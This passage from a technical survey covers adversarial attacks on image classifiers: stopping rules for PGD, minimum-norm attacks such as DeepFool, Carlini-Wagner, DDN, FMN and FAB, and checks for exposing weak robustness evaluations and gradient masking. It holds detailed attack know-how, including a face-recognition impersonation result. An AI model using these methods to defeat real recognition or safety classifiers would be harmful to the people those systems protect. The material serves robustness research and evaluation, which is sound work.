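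At the same computational cost, Spiking-PGD lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on three image data sets further than PGD run for fewer steps, and the advantage was largest at low budgets. Hou and colleagues also prove that the best schedule of layer updates is at least as good as the best early stop. This is true almost by definition, since stopping early is one such schedule, and it doesn't show that their threshold finds a good schedule. They measure cost by counting operations, and performing fewer operations may not take proportionally less time.

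The comparison gives every image the same number of PGD steps, so it leaves out the computation saved by stopping each image once it crosses the decision boundary. An attack can both reuse outputs and stop early, but the success check needs a full forward pass, because logits computed from reused outputs are only approximate. Reuse also makes cycle detection inexact, because the next image depends on the stored outputs as well as the current image.

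### Continuing past the crossing

For robust accuracy, an image that barely crosses the decision boundary counts as much as one that crosses it by a wide margin. An attacker who wants the image to work elsewhere, such as on a randomised model, on another network or after processing, has a reason to continue after the first success. Carlini and Wagner's κ sets how far past the boundary to go. The program should still save the first success, and can also keep the image with the most negative margin so far.

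In the face-recognition study, ordinary PGD's images always matched the photograph that the attack was aimed at, but they matched other photographs of the same person only 16.50% of the time. Wang and colleagues let their own attack run far past the point where the system would accept a match, until its plateau rule ended it, and its images matched the other photographs 94.88% of the time. The system accepts any distance up to 0.428. PGD's images ended at 0.418 on average, and those from Wang and colleagues' attack ended at 0.079.

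The longer attack took about nine times as long per image, and its changes were somewhat more visible, although both attacks had the same limit on perturbation size. The attacks also had different step limits, 40 and 1,000, and perhaps different losses, so the stopping rule may not account for all of the difference in time and visibility.

Transfer to a different network is less predictable. The sign attack that Tao, Dai and colleagues tested transferred worse after 20 steps than after two, so the attacker should test candidates on the target network where possible, or on a third network that stands in for it.

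Transfer attacks also need a different rule for which image to return when they fail. Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This does no harm when the evaluator attacks the model directly, but in a transfer attack it can discard an image that nearly crossed one network's decision boundary and might well cross another's.

### Stopping early in adversarial training

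During training, the stopping rule affects what the network learns as well as how much compute the attack uses. An evaluator only counts how many images cross the decision boundary, but a defender trains the network on those images, so their distance past the boundary also matters.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) recommends stopping PGD soon after the current network misclassifies the image, a method called friendly adversarial training. The reasoning is that a full-strength attack can push an image deep into another class's region. The network then has to learn conflicting labels for similar images, which hurts its accuracy on unmodified images. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) calls the attack PGD-K-τ, where K is the maximum number of steps and τ controls the early stop.

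In a two-class example, stopping the attack at the decision boundary instead of continuing to a margin of −3 nearly halves the size of the training gradient at the true class's logit. An image on the boundary has a CE of 0.69, and the derivative of CE with respect to that logit is −0.5. If the attack continues until the margin is −3, CE rises to 3.05 and the derivative becomes −0.95.

The attack also gets stronger automatically as training proceeds, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. Hou and colleagues schedule a similar progression by reusing many layer outputs early in training and fewer later. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 of 200, then recovered. The final network nearly matched ordinary adversarial training with less than 30% of the computation.

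Doldo and colleagues suggest that cycle detection could also speed up training. The gain would probably be small with the usual ten-step attacks, since even on their most favourable models, the attack ran for more than 30 steps before repeating itself on half of the surviving images.

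## Finding the smallest change that crosses the boundary

A fixed-budget attack can stop at its first crossing, but a minimum-norm attack uses the rest of its run to search for a closer one. A crossing 5 levels away from the original image shows only that the distance to the boundary is at most 5 levels, and there may be another crossing at 3. Each closer crossing lowers this upper bound on the distance.

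An attacker could find the smallest change that crosses the boundary by repeating a fixed-budget attack with different limits. If the distance is a whole number of levels from 1 to 16, the attacker can find it in four runs by halving the range each time. But if a run misses a crossing, the rest of the search goes in the wrong direction, and each limit requires solving a new optimisation problem. In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) reject this approach as too slow. Most minimum-norm attacks instead adjust the size of the change during the run, and several rely on a formula that is exact for linear classifiers.

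### The exact distance for a linear classifier

Let m be the true class's lead over one wrong class, and let g be the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. In a linear classifier, g is the same everywhere, so a change δ lowers the lead by exactly ⟨g, δ⟩. This product is never more than ‖g‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points along g. The lead therefore can't reach 0 until the change has a length of

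distance = m / ‖g‖₂

and the shortest change that gets there is δ = (m / ‖g‖₂²)·g. With several wrong classes, the attacker computes this distance for each and takes the smallest. The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest logit, as the linear example from Antoniou and colleagues showed.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best move shifts every pixel by the same amount along the sign of g. A shift of ε lowers the lead m by ε‖g‖₁, so the distance to the boundary is m / ‖g‖₁.

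The two-pixel image from the first PGD example has a margin of 0.219, and g is (6, −4). The ℓ2 distance is 0.219/7.21 = 0.0304, or 7.75 levels, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.219/10 = 0.0219, or 5.6 levels.

These formulas don't limit pixels to their valid range. The shortest ℓ2 change would raise the first pixel by 6.45 levels and lower the second by 4.30. But the second pixel starts at 4, so it can fall by only 4 levels, and the first has to rise by 6.65 to reach the boundary. Within the valid range, the smallest ℓ2 distance is therefore 7.76 levels, hardly any longer than before, but the smallest ℓ∞ distance grows from 5.6 to 6.65.

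### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the linear formula into an attack on deep networks:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image, and treat the classifier as if it were linear with those gradients.
2. Find the wrong class whose boundary is nearest under this approximation.
3. Move the image to that boundary by the shortest route.
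4. If the predicted class hasn't changed, repeat from the new image.

DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary. Its steps shrink towards 0 as the margin does, so the attack could keep getting closer to the boundary without crossing it. To prevent this, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. multiply the final change by 1.02.

The two-pixel image shows why this overshoot helps. With clipping after each step, the first step takes the pixels to 126.45 and 0, which leaves a margin of 0.005. The second step takes the first pixel to 126.59, still short of the boundary at 126.65. Multiplying the total change by 1.02 takes it to 126.72, and the classifier gets the image wrong. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists a termination criterion "to prevent vanishing updates" among DeepFool's parameters, which is probably this overshoot. That implementation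 also has a maximum number of iterations.

DeepFool need not find the nearest crossing. Take a classifier with two inputs, both 0 at the start, and the margin

m = 1 − x₁ − x₁x₂

At the start, the margin is 1 and g is (1, 0), so DeepFool moves to (1, 0), which is exactly on the boundary. The overshoot then takes it across, at a distance of 1.02 from the start. But the boundary curves towards the starting point, and its nearest point is (0.724, 0.380), at a distance of 0.818. DeepFool's change is 25% too long, and it stops without checking whether a shorter one exists.

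Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. With two classes, it is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, which doesn't necessarily find the closest zero. The attacks below are all designed to improve on the first crossing, and this curved example is a convenient test for them.

### Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum

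Carlini and Wagner put the size of the change and the progress towards a crossing into a single quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

Here f is the margin loss, cut off at κ = 0, and c is a positive weight. The first term pulls the image back to the original, and the second pushes it towards the boundary.

For a linear classifier, moving a distance r along g gives a loss of r² + c·(m − ‖g‖₂·r) up to the boundary and r² beyond it. If c is below 2m/‖g‖₂², the minimum falls short of the boundary and the attack fails. For any larger c, the minimum is exactly on the boundary, at the distance m/‖g‖₂, so c only has to exceed the threshold. For the two-pixel image, ignoring the pixel range, that threshold is 2 × 0.219/52 = 0.0084.

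Clipping the pixel values after each step can disrupt an optimiser with momentum, which doesn't take the clipping into account. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, which can be any real number, so the pixel value always stays in the valid range. As a side effect, very dark and very bright pixels change slowly. A pixel at level 4 out of 255 has w = −2.07, and a small change to w moves that pixel only about a sixteenth as far as the same change would move a mid-grey pixel.

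They minimise the sum with Adam, which adapts its step size to each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but more slowly. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, although on 92% of runs it got within 5% of its final result in 1,000.

This method doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ∞ distance, because the gradient of that distance affects only the pixel that has changed most. Reducing that pixel's change makes another pixel's change the largest, and the attack oscillates between the two. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ. If a run brings all the changes below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and run the attack again. Otherwise the search ends.

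### Searching for the weight, and when a run stops

The attack won't cross the boundary if the weight on the misclassification term is too small, but too large a weight makes the first steps head straight for the boundary regardless of distance, so the attack may settle at a crossing that isn't the nearest. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest weight that works. They found that the resulting distance was within 5% of what the best possible weight would give on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

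The released code multiplies c by ten until a run succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that succeeded. On the curved example, a search starting from c = 0.01 fails at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With c = 1, the minimum is at (0.667, 0.333), where the margin is still 0.11. The search succeeds at 10, then tries 5.5, 3.25, 2.13, 1.56 and 1.28. These weights all exceed 1.05, the threshold for this example, so the minimum for each is at the nearest boundary point.

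A run continues after an image crosses the boundary, and the code saves the closest successful image from any step. To detect plateaus, the code checks the total loss for the batch after every tenth of the step limit, or every 1,000 steps by default. If the loss hasn't fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check, the code ends the run and moves on to the next weight.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, reported how much the stopping rule reduces computation. The attack tried nine weights with up to 10,000 steps each, so it could have used 90,000 gradients. It used 54,007 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total fits the rule exactly, because nine runs that each stop one gradient after a multiple of 1,000 add up to a number ending in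 009.

The attack took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images, even with the abort rule. The search over the weight c is hard to avoid because its best value varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, a factor of 65,536.

### Comparing the objectives by distance

Carlini and Wagner tested their seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST instances, with 20 weights per attack and 10,000 steps per weight. For each image, they attacked a random target class and also looked for the easiest and hardest targets. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances for five of the candidates with the tanh substitution. The success rate was 100% unless the table shows otherwise.

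| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE (f₁) | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Margin loss (f₆) | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Smoothed margin loss (f₇) | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |
| Probability margin (f₂) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Target probability below one half (f₄) | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |

CE always succeeded, but its changes were 25% to 29% longer than the margin loss's. The mean distances include only successful attacks, so the probability margin's fall from 4.55 to 2.93 as the target gets harder doesn't show that it works better on harder targets. Against the hardest targets, it succeeded on just 18% of images, presumably those nearest the boundary.

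The probability margin fails so often because it is almost flat when the classifier is nearly certain of the true class, and in a weighted sum the size of the gradient matters as well as its direction. Xie and colleagues got good results from the same kind of loss, but they used fixed-budget attacks that follow only the gradient's direction, on models trained for robustness.

The method of keeping pixels in range had less effect. For the margin loss and the easiest target, the mean distance was 1.94 with the tanh substitution, 1.95 with clipping after each step, and 2.18 with clipping inside the loss.

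### Why no single weight suits cross-entropy

A fixed c works throughout a run only if the two terms of the sum stay roughly in proportion. Carlini and Wagner measured the average gradient of their cross-entropy objective at about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. A c large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large by the time the attack reaches the boundary.

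A linear classifier with two classes shows the problem. Suppose the margin is 13.86 and g has a length of 10, so the distance to the boundary is 1.386. An untargeted attack minimises the squared distance minus c times CE. The gradients of these two terms balance at the boundary if c is 0.55. But with that weight, gradient descent from the original image stalls after moving about 0.000003, because CE's gradient is so small there. The attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 7,700. The gradient of the CE term at the boundary is then about 14,000 times as large as that of the distance term, so the attack continues far past it. With the margin loss, any c above 0.28 puts the minimum at the boundary.

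This explanation holds for untargeted CE, but it probably doesn't account for the distances in the table, which come from targeted attacks. For untargeted CE, the factor 1 − p_y is about 2⁻²⁰ at a margin of 13.9 and one half at the boundary between two classes, as Carlini and Wagner measured. In a targeted attack, the gradient of the target's CE vanishes at the end rather than at the start.

When only two classes have any real probability, f₇ and the target's CE differ by a constant, so they should lead to the same images. Yet f₇'s changes were about 20% shorter. Some other factor must have made CE's changes longer, perhaps a detail of the implementation.

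### DDN removes the weight

Rony and colleagues avoid the weighted sum. Their attack, called DDN for "decoupled direction and norm", uses the gradient to choose the direction of the change and a separate rule to choose its length. At each step, it does the following:

1. If the current image is a crossing, it multiplies the allowed length by 0.95. If not, it multiplies the length by 1.05.
2. It takes a step of a set size along the gradient of CE.
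3. It rescales the whole change to the new length, clips the pixels to their valid range and rounds them to whole levels.

DDN initially sets the perturbation length to 1 and reduces the gradient step size from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. It stops after a fixed number of steps, usually 100, 300 or 1,000, and returns the smallest perturbation it has found that crosses the boundary.

On the curved example, without rounding, the length goes from 1 to 1.05 and DDN crosses the boundary at (1.05, 0). The length then shrinks to 0.998, 0.948, 0.900 and 0.855, and DDN still crosses each time because the gradient turns the change towards the nearest point on the boundary. At 0.812, no change of that length can cross, so the length grows to 0.853. DDN then alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One decrease and one increase multiply the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length of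 the changes that cross shrinks by 0.25% every two steps.

The 5% figure comes from the smallest change an image file can record. Changing one value by one level gives a length of 1/255, or 0.0039. Starting from a length of 1, a hundred decreases of 5% give 0.0059, which is just about short enough for rounding to produce a one-level change.

CE works better in DDN than in a weighted sum, because DDN ignores the size of the gradient and uses only the predicted class to determine whether to increase or decrease the length of the change.

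In 100 steps on MNIST, DDN reached a mean distance within 5% of what the Carlini and Wagner attack reached with 54,007 gradients. On ImageNet, it attacked 1,000 images in under ten minutes.

### FMN estimates the first length

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to four norms. Their attack, FMN, replaces CE with the logit margin, and DDN's fixed starting length with an estimate from the linear distance formula. Until the first crossing, each new limit is the current length of the change plus the estimated distance that remains:

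ε = ‖δ‖ + m / ‖∇m‖

As before, the gradient's norm is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. On the curved example, the first limit is 0 + 1/1 = 1, the same as DeepFool's first step.

After a crossing, FMN multiplies the limit by 1 − γ and caps the result at the size of the smallest change that has crossed so far. If a later image returns to the correct side, FMN multiplies the limit by 1 + γ. γ shrinks along a cosine curve, for example from 0.05 to 0.0001. In a 100-step run with those values, γ is 0.025 at step 50 and 0.0013 at step 90, so the final adjustments are much finer than DDN's constant 5%. The gradient step size also shrinks along a cosine curve.

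DDN always rescales the change to exactly the chosen length. FMN shortens the change only when it exceeds that length, which leaves it freer to explore, especially under norms that favour changing few pixels. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit on length, so the first steps can explore the loss freely.

Pintor and colleagues counted how many queries FMN needed to get within 10% of the median distance it found after 1,000. It needed between 5 and 34 under the ℓ∞ norm, depending on the model, and up to 631 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. These figures measure how soon FMN approaches its own final answer, which may still be longer than the true distance. Even an error of less than 10% can make an image wrongly count as robust, as when the true distance is 0.48, the attack reports 0.52, and the limit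 is the usual ℓ2 value of 0.5.

### FAB returns towards the original

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack. Like DeepFool, FAB treats the classifier as linear at the current image and picks the nearest boundary. It then finds the point on that approximate boundary nearest the current image and the point nearest the original. The next image is a weighted average of these two points, plus an overshoot of 5%. In the small-image tests, the point nearest the original gets at most 10% of the weight.

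When a step crosses the boundary, FAB saves the image if it is the closest so far, then moves back 10% of the way to the original and continues from there. If the step doesn't cross, FAB continues from the current image. On the curved example, the first step crosses at (1.05, 0) and FAB moves back to (0.945, 0). The gradient there has a nonzero component for the second input, so the next step crosses at (0.954, 0.055), which reduces the distance to the original from 1.05 to 0.955.

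FAB accounts for the pixel range when it computes the nearest points, whereas DeepFool clips afterwards. On the two-pixel image, FAB would directly target pixel values of 126.65 and 0. After its last step, it checks three points between its best crossing and the original image, choosing each by assuming that the margin changes linearly between the two ends.

FAB has no step size to tune, because the estimated distances determine every move. Those distances don't depend on the scale of the logits, since multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies both the margin and its gradient by 1,000. Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same image at any logit scale, assuming exact arithmetic. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD on CE left 90.2% robust accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million and chose a better step size, it left 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without either adjustment.

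Each step of FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit, which is slow to compute with a thousand classes. Croce and Hein therefore also offer a version that follows the boundary with one chosen class at a time and accepts any misclassification it finds on the way.

### MarginAttack follows the boundary

MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between a restoration move, which takes a DeepFool step towards the boundary, and a projection move, which shortens the change while keeping the margin roughly constant. Under the ℓ2 norm, the projection move shifts the input along the boundary.

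On the curved example, the first restoration move reaches (1, 0). From there, moving along the boundary shortens the change if the first input falls and the second rises by the same amount. If the projection move goes to (0.75, 0.25), the length of the change drops to 0.79, but the margin is 0.06, so the image is back on the correct side. The next restoration move reaches (0.787, 0.272), just across the boundary at a distance of 0.833, so one round has removed most of DeepFool's error.

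The restoration moves target a margin slightly below 0 and use a constant step factor. The projection moves shrink in proportion to 1/√k at move k under the ℓ2 norm and 1/k under ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues usually make 200 moves. In each of the first ten restoration moves, the attack compares all likely wrong classes and picks the one that gives the shortest change. The last 20 moves are all restoration moves, because ending on a projection move could leave the image correctly classified.

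MarginAttack provably converges to a nearest boundary point, but only locally. The attack must first enter a region that contains a single best point. The proof assumes that, within this region, the gradient doesn't vanish and the boundary doesn't curve around the original image more sharply than a ball centered on the image and reaching the boundary. It allows the gradient to jump, as it does in networks with ReLUs. The boundary may still be closer to the image outside the region, and the theorem gives no way to check whether the attack has entered a suitable region.

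### Why most of these attacks end on a step limit

The attacker can't tell from any result during the run that the search is finished. There may always be a closer crossing than the one found, and a failure at a shorter length may only mean that the attack missed a crossing there. At the nearest boundary point, the change and g point in the same direction, at least under the ℓ2 norm and away from the pixel limits. An attack could test for that, but any locally nearest point would also pass.

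The schedules for shrinking the step size also depend on the iteration limit. A cosine schedule computes each step size from the total number of iterations, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. An attacker who ends the longer run after 100 iterations stops while the step size is still large.

| Attack | Loss | Step rule | Stopping rule | Known guarantee |
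|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Lead over each wrong class | Full step to the nearest linearised boundary | First crossing | Exact for linear classifiers, ignoring the pixel range and overshoot |
| Carlini and Wagner | Squared distance plus c times the margin loss | Adam | Step limit or plateau, for each c | None for deep networks |
| DDN | CE | Gradient step shrinks on a cosine curve; length changes by 5% | Step limit | None |
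| FMN | Logit margin | Gradient step and change in limit both shrink on cosine curves | Step limit | None |
| FAB | Lead over each wrong class | Estimated distances set each move | Step limit, then three search steps | Same result at any logit scale |
| MarginAttack | Logit margin with a small offset | Projection moves shrink as 1/√k or 1/k | Move limit; last 20 are restoration only | Local convergence under assumptions |

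These attacks can still stop early in some cases. Croce and Hein note that an evaluator who cares only about certain limits on the size of the change can stop FAB once it crosses the boundary within the smallest limit. Zhang and colleagues report that MarginAttack settled within about 20 moves in the run they plotted, and suggest that 30 would be enough when speed matters more than accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues also used fixed budgets in 2026. They gave each attack in their pool 500 steps and recorded the best distance throughout. When they divided a total budget among the attacks, they gave some only 100 or 200 queries because further steps rarely made the change smaller. They counted forward and backward passes as separate queries.

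The pool includes DDN, FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. The new attack uses the linear distance formula to set its first limit on the size of the change. Like FMN, it then shrinks the limit when the image crosses the boundary and expands it when the image doesn't. It keeps APGD's checkpoints but restarts from the closest image that has crossed the boundary so far, instead of the image with the highest loss.

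## Judging whether a failed attack means a robust input

When an attack fails to find an adversarial example, evaluators should suspect the attack before they credit the model, because attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. The record of the failed run is the easiest evidence to check. Evaluators can then try attacks that search differently, then larger collections of attacks, and finally mathematical proof, which is practical only for some networks.

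Published advice on evaluating defences hasn't been enough to prevent mistakes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues reviewed best practices in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) because other researchers had quickly disproved the claims of most papers proposing defences. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried to design attacks against their own methods.

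### Inspecting the run

Pintor and colleagues turned this kind of advice into six automatic tests:

1. Before the attack, compute the gradient of the loss on about ten images. If it is zero or causes an error, the attack can't work.
2. On the same images, measure how much the loss jumps between neighbouring points. If it jumps a lot, the gradient is a poor guide.
3. After the attack, look for silent successes, where the run found a crossing but returned a different image.
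4. Check whether the loss was still improving over the last ten steps.
5. If the attacker worked on a simplified copy of the model, check whether the images that fool the copy also fool the real model.
6. If the attack still fails, run it on about ten images with no limit on the size of the change. It should always succeed.

A zero gradient often comes from a component with no useful derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. The attacker can compute the logits with the real compression, then compute the gradient as if compression returned its input unchanged. This works because a compressed image looks much like the original. Oversized logits can also cause zero gradients, and in that case rescaling them should lower robust accuracy sharply, by more than the one- or two-point shift that is normal with cross-entropy (CE).

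For the second test, Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, average the relative change in the loss, and flag the image if the average is 10% or more. If the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs by 0.08 on average at the nearby points, the change is 16%, so the test flags the image. The usual remedy for a flagged image is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of it. Because the measure is relative, a tiny change in the loss can trigger the flag when the classifier is confident. At a CE of 0.0001, an average change of 0.00002 is 20%.

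Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defences, with 100 images each. The table compares robust accuracy under the original attack with robust accuracy after they fixed the problems.

| Defence | Main warning signs | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer | Jumping loss, silent successes | 67% | 9% |
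| Random changes to the input | Jumping loss, silent successes | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of varied networks | Loss still improving after 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | Loss still improving | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Images fooled only the simplified copy | 74% | 1% |
| Classifier with a class for rejected inputs | Loss still improving | 75% | 3% |

The tests raised no warnings on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. But Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that other researchers had already broken, so the table doesn't show how often the tests would catch an unknown mistake.

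A good off-the-shelf attack would have exposed some of these defences, depending on the loss. APGD with CE left defensive distillation at 99% robust accuracy, while DLR reduced it to 0%. CE worked better on the detector, reducing robust accuracy to 3%, compared with 68% for DLR. DLR also did worse on the classifier with a rejection class, because that model gives strange inputs nearly equal scores for every class, which makes DLR's denominator tiny.

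The test with no limit on the change is harder to interpret. It raised a warning on all six further models that Pintor and colleagues examined, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Later results suggest that the warning is much stronger when the unlimited attack fails on every image than when it fails on only some. On a network by Stutz and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, and APGD with the normal limit left 90% robust accuracy. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a network by the same team and measured 0%. On a network by Rebuffi and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on four or five images out of ten, depending on the loss, and APGD left about 65%. Scionis and colleagues measured 61.9% on a network by that team, both with AutoAttack and with a larger set of attacks. The two studies may not have tested identical networks,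 and they may have treated low-confidence predictions differently.

### Larger budgets and attacks without gradients

Comparing the accuracies measured at two budgets is enough to reveal some failed attacks. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 12/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy is 50% at 8/255 and 52% at 12/255, the attack failed at the larger budget on some inputs for which it had already found adversarial examples at the smaller one.

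Testing at a very large budget can expose a weak attack on any model. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can change every pixel value to 128, which turns every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. If accuracy under attack is still 40% at this budget, the attack has failed to find an existing adversarial example for at least 30% of the images. Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to test at several budgets, and at least one should be this large.

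The evaluator can also try random noise, a single FGSM step or a gradient-free search such as Square Attack on the images that survived. If any of these finds an adversarial example, the gradient attack missed it. Gradient-free searches usually do worse than gradient attacks because they have less information. If one does better, the gradients are probably misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. RobustBench flags an evaluation when robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks.

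Li and colleagues found this pattern in the unstable CIFAR-100 run detected using FOSC, the convergence measure. They trained the network with TRADES, which keeps the network's probabilities on attacked images close to those on the originals. The table compares the run's robust accuracy with that of a regular run that differed only in its random seed.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
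| Ten-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD on CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD on DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

On the regular network, Square Attack was weaker than APGD and FAB. On the unstable one, it was stronger by more than 6 points.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if robust accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With a moderate weight on keeping the probabilities close, this happened in all ten runs at a batch size of 128, in seven at 256 and in none at 512. Doubling the weight or using a much lower learning rate almost eliminated the problem. During training, the unstable network sometimes classified attacked images more accurately than the originals, which is another warning sign.

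### When unstable gradients predict weakness

An evaluator can also compare the gradients at successive steps of the attack. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. In the unstable TRADES run, the similarity changed sharply in the same epoch as FOSC. Li and colleagues plotted this for individual runs, so they didn't establish how often the signal gives false alarms.

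Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by having the network draw a label at random from its predicted probabilities and reinforcing the correct draws. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way, the cosine similarity between successive PGD gradients was about −0.2, compared with about 0.8 after ordinary training. The gradients were also about a sixth as long.

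The table gives accuracy under three attacks. Only the figures within a row are comparable, because the attacks may have used different budgets.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| APGD on CE | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Images made by attacking the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The apparent gain of 51 points under PGD almost disappears under the other attacks. PGD's budget alone should have raised suspicion, because an ℓ2 limit of 7.0 is enough to change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 32 levels. A network without adversarial training is unlikely to withstand such an attack more than half the time. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training hides adversarial examples from the attack without removing them.

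They report that combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 36.27% accuracy under APGD on CE, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. Some of that advantage may be real, but this network's gradients are misleading too. Its accuracy was 46.91% when PGD attacked it directly, but only 22.56% on images made by attacking the network trained with adversarial training alone, so its robust accuracy at that perturbation budget is at most 22.56%.

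A network with less stable gradients can have higher measured robust accuracy. Durgule compared two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks. One had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 at the first attack step and 8.35% robust accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.2, while the other had 0.20 and 68.24%. Durgule didn't run a gradient-free attack, so masked gradients may have inflated the 68.24% figure.

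Durgule's finding that loss curves do not distinguish these two networks is also weaker than it looks. The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks were almost equally robust, with accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. Their accuracies differed greatly only at ε = 0.2.

Low similarity between gradients is therefore a good reason to try Square Attack or adversarial images generated using another network, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model is weak.

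### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack builds some of this variety into a fixed sequence:

1. untargeted APGD on CE
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with nine targets
3. FAB, also with nine targets
4. Square Attack

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the attacks before it. One successful attack is enough to count an image as not robust, so attacking it again would waste computation without changing robust accuracy. The fastest attack runs first, which leaves fewer images for the slower ones.

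The accuracies AutoAttack prints after each part are cumulative. Zou and colleagues list identical accuracies for targeted APGD and FAB for each of their four networks, so their table is almost certainly cumulative too. They treat 11.96% as the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy under Square Attack, but it is probably the accuracy that remained after all four parts.

*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, July 2025) tested which parts can be left out by attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on each of four networks at ε = 8/255. The table gives the robust accuracy after each part, calculated from the paper's success rates, and the average number of queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

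| Network | APGD on CE | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square | Queries, first two parts | Queries, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 1,440 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 1,260 | 5,791 |
| XCiT-L12 | 60.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 1,261 | 5,746 |
| ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 13.7% | 610 | 1,766 |

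On the first three networks, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the queries but broke at most one more image in 1,000. Random starting points and averaging the gradient over several passes changed the final figure by at most 0.2 points. But on the k-winners network, whose gradients are misleading, Square Attack broke another 96 images.

Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and the full sequence when an evaluator suspects gradient masking. But it is often Square Attack that reveals the masking. As a compromise, an evaluator can run it on 100 randomly chosen survivors. If it breaks none, it would probably break fewer than 3% of the rest. On the k-winners network it broke 41% of the survivors, so a sample of 100 would have exposed the problem.

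Even the full sequence can miss adversarial examples that an attack designed for the defence would find. A k-winners network still classified 9% of images correctly under Pintor and colleagues' corrected attack, compared with 13.7% under AutoAttack here, although the two tests used different images and perhaps different networks.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

A new attack can look better than an old one because it uses more computation. Counting steps doesn't correct for this, because restarts and searches over settings add passes through the network. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Its program wraps the model, counts the passes and saves the adversarial example closest to the original image. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns zero gradients so that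 the attack can't make further progress.

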